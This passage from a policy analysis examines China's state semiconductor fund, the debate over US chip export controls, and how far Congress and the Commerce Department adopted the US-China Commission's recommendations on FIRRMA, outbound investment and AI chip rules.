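Chinese chipmakers spend far more than that on equipment. Particle News' *House China panel seeks sweeping ban on chipmaking tools*, a summary of the select committee's findings, reports that they bought about $38 billion of it from the five largest American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers in 2024, up 66 percent from 2022. Phase III's yearly average is about 8 percent of that amount. If the shareholders pay in all the capital over ten years, as the state banks among them said they expected to, the average rises to $4.75 billion, or 12.5 percent.

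This comparison understates the fund's importance because the fund rarely pays for a project alone. The Wuxi plant had a budget of $6.7 billion. Hua Hong's companies, the Big Fund and a city investment company were to supply $4.02 billion in equity, and loans were to cover the rest. The fund's $1.17 billion was 29 percent of the equity and about 17 percent of the total budget, so other sources were to provide nearly five dollars for each dollar from the fund. If all of Phase III's money went into projects on those terms, its $3.2 billion a year would be part of about $18 billion in total annual spending.

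That is an upper estimate of the fund's influence. Some of the $18 billion would go to buildings and other costs besides tools, and Hua Hong or the city might have gone ahead without the fund. But the fund's participation probably makes state banks more willing to lend.

The fund can also connect buyers and sellers, because it owns shares both in chip plants and in the Chinese companies that want to supply them. This can help new toolmakers, which need a working plant to test their machines. The government can also order chipmakers to buy Chinese tools. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities were requiring chipmakers to use at least 50 percent domestic equipment when they added capacity.

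### Corruption, bankruptcy and the market for tools

The fund's record gives some reason to doubt that more money will produce better chips. In July 2022 the Communist Party's anti-corruption agency announced investigations of Ding Wenwu, the fund's president, and Lu Jun, a former head of Sino IC Capital. It also investigated several of their colleagues. Investigators never published a full account of which investments were corrupt, so outsiders cannot calculate how much money was wasted. The state still had confidence in the fund. The Wuxi and Yangtze Memory investments followed within about eight months, and Phase III was larger than either earlier phase.

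Tsinghua Unigroup, which had tried to buy Micron, failed on a larger scale. It had borrowed heavily to expand, defaulted on a bond in November 2020 and entered court-supervised restructuring in 2021. A consortium led by Wise Road and JAC, the two firms that BIS later listed, took it over in 2022. Its former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, received a suspended death sentence for corruption in May 2025. Yet Yangtze Memory, which Unigroup had controlled, survived with the Big Fund among its shareholders and went on to make competitive storage chips. The holding company's collapse did not stop the chip production that matters for export controls.

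The Commission has also recorded much waste. It cites a study finding that subsidies to listed Chinese companies did little for productivity and tended to go to the less productive ones. In the chip industry, more than 13,000 businesses registered in 2020, and in 2025 the government was struggling to find buyers for weak firms it wanted to merge. The Commission argued that Beijing does not aim at efficiency and will tolerate losses to gain capacity. That is reasonable, but it makes success hard to measure, because almost any loss then counts as acceptable.

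Market shares are a better test of whether domestic supply is replacing imports. An estimate in the trade press in January 2026 put the domestic share of the equipment Chinese chipmakers installed in 2025 at about 35 percent, up from 25 percent in 2024. The method is unclear, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figure. Chinese companies have done best in equipment for cleaning, etching and thin-film deposition, where Naura, AMEC and Piotech compete.

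The fund's companies have almost no share of the advanced production market in lithography, which projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer. The Dutch company ASML sold most of its immersion lithography systems to China in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Silverado's *China’s Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026) reported that Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment reached a record in 2025. The fund's companies were selling more tools, but Chinese chipmakers were expanding so quickly that they also bought more from abroad.

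China's domestic supply of chipmaking equipment has weakened export controls on some machines but hardly at all on others. Washington has the most to gain from restricting sales of lithography machines, where it also depends most on the Dutch government.

### Whether the controls helped China

Critics of the controls argue that they won Chinese toolmakers customers that subsidies alone could not. Before 2022 a chipmaker such as SMIC had little reason to risk its output on an unproven domestic machine when it could buy a better one from Applied Materials. The risk of losing that supplier gave it a reason to try domestic tools. Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, describes a report that concluded Chinese companies had benefited from the restrictions. *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, by MERICS, a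 German institute that studies China, finds a similar pattern in AI. Chinese official documents were still calling for international cooperation in the field before Washington began to restrict it, and the emphasis on independence grew afterward.

Supporters of the controls reply that China was already trying to replace foreign suppliers. The 2014 guidelines and the fund itself came eight years before the first BIS package, and a Chinese toolmaker with a good product would eventually have taken business from American companies anyway. On this view, the controls hastened that loss but denied China advanced chips while AI was developing fastest.

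The evidence for that benefit is fairly strong. The Commission found that Huawei's and Cambricon's AI chips still trail those of Nvidia and AMD (AsiaOne, *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs*, 2026). Chinese military buyers repeatedly sought Nvidia processors between 2019 and 2025 for uses that included nuclear simulation, according to procurement records (吳, *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告*, 2026). They probably would not have done so if Chinese chips had worked as well. In December 2026 Yan Junjie, the founder of the Chinese AI company MiniMax, called limited computing power the biggest constraint on its newest model, a Chinese state newspaper reported (Chi and Xu, *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, 2026). Yan also said that the company had redesigned its system to get far more out of its hardware.

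The controls are not the only cause of the computing gap, and they have not completely cut off Chinese companies' access to Nvidia chips. Chinese companies used the chips remotely through data centres in Malaysia, and Nvidia legally sold $2.4 billion of its older Hopper chips in China in the third quarter of 2026, according to Stan. Sales like these narrow the gap, but they also slow China's progress toward self-sufficiency by giving its AI companies less reason to buy from Huawei. The Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a choice between making deals with Beijing over technology and enforcing the controls strictly, and says something in between is more likely than either.

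The two sides are partly measuring different things, with critics looking at who will make China's tools in ten years and supporters at how much computing power China has now. The controls may have both widened the gap in AI chips and given Naura and Piotech customers they would otherwise have waited years to win. The critics' argument is strongest in etching and deposition, where Chinese substitutes exist, and weakest in lithography, where the fund has been spending since 2014 but chipmakers still buy from ASML.

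## Which recommendations Congress and the Commerce Department took up

After 2016, Congress and BIS did many things that the Commission wanted, but it is much harder to show that they acted because the Commission asked. A measure fairly counts as taking up a recommendation only if it came later and does the same thing, and if a bill, committee report, sponsor's statement or rule notice credits the Commission.

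A recommendation that meets all three conditions counts as adopted. It counts as partly adopted if the measure is credited to the Commission but covers only part of the proposal, parallel if a similar measure has no documented link to it, and not adopted if no similar measure followed. The test probably misses some influence, because congressional staff can borrow an idea without naming its source, and finding a forgotten floor speech that credits the Commission could raise a grade. But without the credit requirement, any adviser who recommended popular measures would look influential.

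The Commission uses a looser standard for adoption. In a 2025 entry in *Recommendations*, its online list, it wrote that Congress had adopted "many" of its 2017 proposals on CFIUS through the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA).

### FIRRMA, clause by clause

FIRRMA became law in August 2018 as part of the annual defence act. Its main change was to let CFIUS review some foreign investments that fell short of control. The US business had to handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and the investment had to give the investor a board seat, access to private technical information or a say in important decisions. Because the Big Fund usually takes minority stakes, the new rules were much better suited to reviewing its kind of investment than the old test of control.

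| Commission's proposal | What FIRRMA did | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Bar state-owned companies from taking control of US firms (2016) and state-controlled ones from buying US assets (2017) | Kept case-by-case review | Not adopted |
| Review every other Chinese purchase of a controlling interest | Required filings for some purchases by government-backed buyers from any country | Parallel |
| Review businesses that Chinese companies build from scratch | Covered land near ports and military sites | Parallel, but much narrower |
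| Count joint ventures, venture capital and licensing as control | Covered minority stakes that bring access or influence | Parallel |
| Ban Chinese control of critical technologies and infrastructure | Widened review of them | Not adopted |
| Test whether each purchase benefits the US economy | Nothing similar | Not adopted |
| Judge buyers of media companies by their record on Communist Party propaganda | Nothing similar | Not adopted |
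| Have Congress appoint a panel to oversee CFIUS | Nothing similar | Not adopted |

Of the nine points on the 2017 list, three have a parallel in FIRRMA and five do not. The ninth would have let any CFIUS member agency bring up a deal, which Treasury regulations already largely allowed. It is therefore generous to say that "many" of the points were taken up, and whether the Commission deserves credit for those that were is a separate question.

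The dates further weaken the Commission's claim. Senator John Cornyn, who sponsored the bill, outlined it in a speech on 22 June 2017, according to JD Supra, and introduced it on 8 November, a week before the Commission published its 2017 report. Only changes made between the report's publication and July 2018, when Congress agreed on the final text, could have come from the 2017 list. Covington (2018) described the final version as transformational for CFIUS. The most important change in that period went against the Commission. Cornyn's original bill would have let CFIUS review some transfers of technology to foreign joint ventures, but IBM and other companies objected, and Congress left those transfers to export controls.

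The Commission could have influenced Cornyn earlier, through its 2016 report or its January 2017 hearing on Chinese investment. But he did not propose the ban the Commission had recommended in 2016. The law firm Steptoe quotes his explanation at the bill's launch, "China is eating our lunch", and notes that the bill did not name China. David Hanke, a former Cornyn aide, testified to the Commission three years after FIRRMA passed (Hanke 2021, *David Hanke Testimony*), which shows that the two offices had contact but not that the Commission shaped the law.

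The final text, reproduced in UNCTAD's *Investment Laws Navigator*, opens with a Commerce Department estimate that 12 million American workers owe their jobs to foreign investment, which suggests that the law was not meant as a ban. But two of its less prominent provisions are close to what the Commission had wanted, and this report counts both as parallel. Congress suggested that CFIUS consider patterns of recent purchases, a problem the Commission had raised in 2016. It also ordered the Commerce Department to report every two years on Chinese investment in the United States, including how well it matched Made in China 2025. In 2015 the Commission had asked for a similar public assessment showing which investments had Chinese government support.

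FIRRMA's filing requirement would have covered some of the Big Fund's deals more clearly than others. Under the Treasury's 2020 regulations, a buyer that is at least 49 percent owned by a foreign government must file if it is acquiring at least 25 percent of a US business in one of the sensitive categories. A purchase by the fund itself would normally require a filing. Grand Chip's bid for Aixtron might not have, because the fund's leasing company supplied finance to Grand Chip but held no shares in it. A separate rule for export-controlled technology might still have required a filing for that deal.

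Congress had considered an economic test for CFIUS reviews and decided against it. The Congressional Research Service (2018) described a split between policymakers who wanted CFIUS to protect favoured industries and others who would let it review more deals, but only for security risks. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *FIRRMA* argued that CFIUS was not designed to judge economic security and already had too much work. Lawyers Wakely and Indorf (2018) wanted any reform to keep the country open to foreign investors.

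The Commission continued to seek broader investment reviews, asking Congress in 2023 to let CFIUS review investments that could help another country become technologically self-sufficient. In 2025 it went further and proposed a presumption against such investments. It also repeated its request, first made in 2017, for a review of new Chinese-built businesses. *Comments to the US Treasury Department Regarding the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, also calls for a new FIRRMA that is tougher on China.

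### Export-control law and federal purchasing

The Commission's later proposals on chips and technology did no better.

| Recommendation | What followed | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2020: when sanctioning a Chinese company, sanction its parent too | No general rule | Not adopted |
| 2021: have a White House group choose technologies to control | The Commerce Department kept the job | Not adopted |
| 2021: screen outbound investment | Order of August 2023, law of December 2025 | Parallel |
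| 2022 and 2024: report export licences to Congress | Law of August 2025 | Parallel |
| 2024: require notice of passive investment in China | Exemptions for most of it | Not adopted |
| 2025: adopt a "policy of denial" for the most restricted exports | Looser limits on some AI chips | Not adopted |
| 2025: rent out the most advanced chips instead of selling them | November 2026 rule restricting rentals | Not adopted |

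Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in the same defence act as FIRRMA. The reform act gave BIS a permanent legal basis for its controls, which presidents had mostly maintained under emergency powers since 2001. It also required the government to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies that needed control. The Commission had proposed a similar official list of critical technologies in 2017, but that list was meant for blocking acquisitions, whereas technologies identified under the reform act become subject to export licences. The Commission did not ask for a new export-control statute between 2015 and 2017, so most of the reform act has no corresponding recommendation.

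By 2021 the Commission thought BIS was identifying those technologies too slowly. It proposed a group in the president's office, chaired by the defence secretary, that could order BIS to impose controls. This would have moved power away from the Commerce Department, which also promotes exports, but given the military the most influence over decisions with large commercial costs.

Of the Commission's recommendations, Congress most closely followed those on export licensing. In 2022 the Commission asked for twice-yearly reports on export licences for China, and in 2024 it asked BIS to tell congressional committees about each licence for a company on the Entity List within 30 days. In August 2025 President Trump signed a law requiring an annual report on applications for such licences. The annual report gives Congress much of the same information, but too late to object to a particular sale.

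The 2022 defence act contains the measure most directly aimed at the fund's companies. From December 2027, federal agencies may not buy electronics containing chips from SMIC, Yangtze Memory (YMTC) or ChangXin Memory (CXMT), and the government can extend the ban to other chipmakers connected to the Chinese state. None of the Commission's recommendations from 2015 to 2025 calls for such a ban or names the Big Fund. In November 2022 the Commission did ask for a public report on Chinese parts in American weapons and for federal suppliers in critical industries to disclose their subcontractors. Cornyn and Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had already proposed the purchasing ban that September.

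### Outbound investment

Outbound investment screening limits what Americans can invest in sensitive industries abroad. The Commission first proposed it in November 2021, as part of a plan to review companies moving critical production to China. Senators John Cornyn and Bob Casey had already introduced a bill with a similar purpose that May.

In August 2023 President Biden ordered the Treasury to restrict investment in Chinese chips, quantum computing and AI. The Treasury's rules, which took effect in January 2025, ban investment in the most advanced chip work and require notice of much of the rest. An American could still invest alongside the Big Fund in some legacy chip projects after notifying the Treasury.

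In its 2024 report, the Commission went further, recommending a dedicated office, restrictions that matched export controls and a notice system that also covered passive investments, such as shares bought through an index fund. It also proposed ending tax breaks for investments in companies on the Entity List, which would have made holding shares in SMIC less attractive. The law of December 2025 gave the screening programme a firmer legal basis and extended it to hypersonics and high-performance computing, but Congress left the programme with the Treasury and exempted most publicly traded securities.

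The Commission's influence is more plausible here than with FIRRMA, because four years passed between its first proposal and the law, and its support could have helped sustain interest in the idea. But Biden's order came before the law, and Congress mainly built on a system the Treasury was already running.

### The Entity List and the November 2026 rule

BIS appears never to have put the Big Fund on the Entity List. It listed SMIC in December 2020 over links to China's military industry, and Yangtze Memory two years later over the risk that it would supply Huawei and the surveillance company Hikvision. The Commission had not recommended either listing, or the 2024 listings of the investment firms Wise Road and JAC.

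Listing the fund would have little direct effect because it buys shares, not chips or machines. The Commission's 2020 proposal on parent companies would not have changed much either, because the fund usually holds a minority stake. BIS did roughly the reverse in September 2025, extending restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but suspended that rule in November during a trade truce with China.

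The administration also soon departed from the Commission's 2025 advice. Breaking Defense (2025) explains that the recommended "policy of denial" would have replaced the existing presumption that BIS should refuse certain licences, under which officials can still approve some. The next month, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China.

The "rent" proposal might seem to be a source for the rule that BIS issued on 16 November 2026, since both deal with Chinese companies that use American chips over the internet. 吳 reported that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is under US sanctions, had leased computing power and bought H200 chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires suppliers to get a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. *Commerce moves to place new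 restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson 2026) reported that BIS also imposed licence requirements on five more countries.

The Commission wanted to replace chip sales with supervised rentals through the cloud. Its proposal would have created a licence exception for Chinese customers, provided that cloud companies checked their identity and reported suspicious use. Renting lets an American company cut off a customer, which Nvidia cannot do once it has sold a chip. BIS instead issued a rule that made rentals harder to supply, which gives Chinese companies less computing power but also less reason to keep depending on American providers. The rule came out two days before the Commission's 2026 report, so the report cannot have prompted it.

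The Office of the US Trade Representative, which is separate from the Commerce Department, set a tariff on legacy chips that starts at zero and rises in June 2027. The Commission had asked the office in 2018 and 2022 to identify the trade practices and subsidies that harmed American producers, but those requests were too general to explain a tariff on chips.

### Who else wanted the same measures

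The White House had more direct influence over FIRRMA than the Commission did. According to Crowell & Moring (2018), the White House endorsed Cornyn's bill on 24 January 2018 and said it wanted to protect security while keeping the United States open to investment. A Pentagon study circulating in 2017 had warned that Chinese venture investors could obtain technology without taking control of a company. That warning fits FIRRMA's main change much better than the ban the Commission recommended in 2016 does.

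The House Select Committee on the CCP is a more likely source of pressure on AI chips than the Commission. It had made nearly 150 proposals, some of them on export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm. MLex's *US House committee warns China maintains pathways to procure AI chips* (2026) reports that the committee warned in April 2026 that China was using American chips remotely. Committee members can also introduce bills and vote on them. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the November rule without mentioning the Commission.

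The scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, may explain the rule's timing better than any adviser's influence does. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The remote-access problem was already known, so the scandal better explains why BIS acted in November than what it chose to restrict.

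One way to separate the Commission's influence from that of others is to look for unusual proposals that later became law. The best candidates in FIRRMA were the oversight panel and the propaganda test for buyers of media companies, but Congress adopted neither. Most of the proposals that did have parallels in the law also had the support of a senator, the Pentagon or the White House. This suggests that the Commission did not have a large independent effect, though it may have had a smaller one, such as persuading a hesitant member to support a bill.

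### Proposals still before Congress

The Commission's largest pending proposal is its 2025 plan for a single economic statecraft agency. The agency would combine BIS with the Treasury office that runs financial sanctions and with export-control offices from the State and Defense Departments. It would have access to intelligence, its own law enforcement powers and a head who reports to the president or one cabinet member. The Commission argued that nobody is clearly responsible for enforcement now.

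A merger could help investigators trace a shell company that both buys chips and moves money. It would also disrupt agencies whose staff are already busy, and a single agency could make the same mistake across every programme. The Commission acknowledged that a merger would probably take several years, so it also asked for quicker improvements at BIS, including technology to track advanced chips and rewards for whistleblowers.

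In 2026 the Commission proposed amending the Export Control Reform Act to require companies exporting advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales do not displace American supply. Radio Free Asia reports that this would cover advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, all of which AI chips need. The rule would matter most during a shortage, because when factories have spare capacity an exporter could easily certify a sale, and it would go ahead however useful the chip was to China's military.

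In October 2025 the Senate had already passed a defence bill that would have made chipmakers serve American customers first, but Congress dropped that provision from the final law. In January 2026 BIS imposed a similar supply condition on sales of chips such as the H200. The Commission's proposal would put the principle into law, so BIS could not remove it by changing a regulation.

Pressure on Congress grew after the Nvidia scandal. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) criticised Washington for protecting loopholes that China exploits. Derek Scissors is a former member of the Commission, so its ideas can reach Congress through former members. A June 2026 House amendment (Moylan, 2026) would take the milder step of requiring annual reports on China's AI capabilities, including the chips designed by Huawei.

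The Washington Sun reported that, as of 3 December 2026, Congress was still considering stricter chip controls for the annual defence bill and lawmakers were seeking President Trump's approval. If a certification requirement passes in that bill, it will come only a few weeks after the Commission's recommendation. The requirement would still more likely have come from the Senate's 2025 provision, unless the sponsors credit the Commission.
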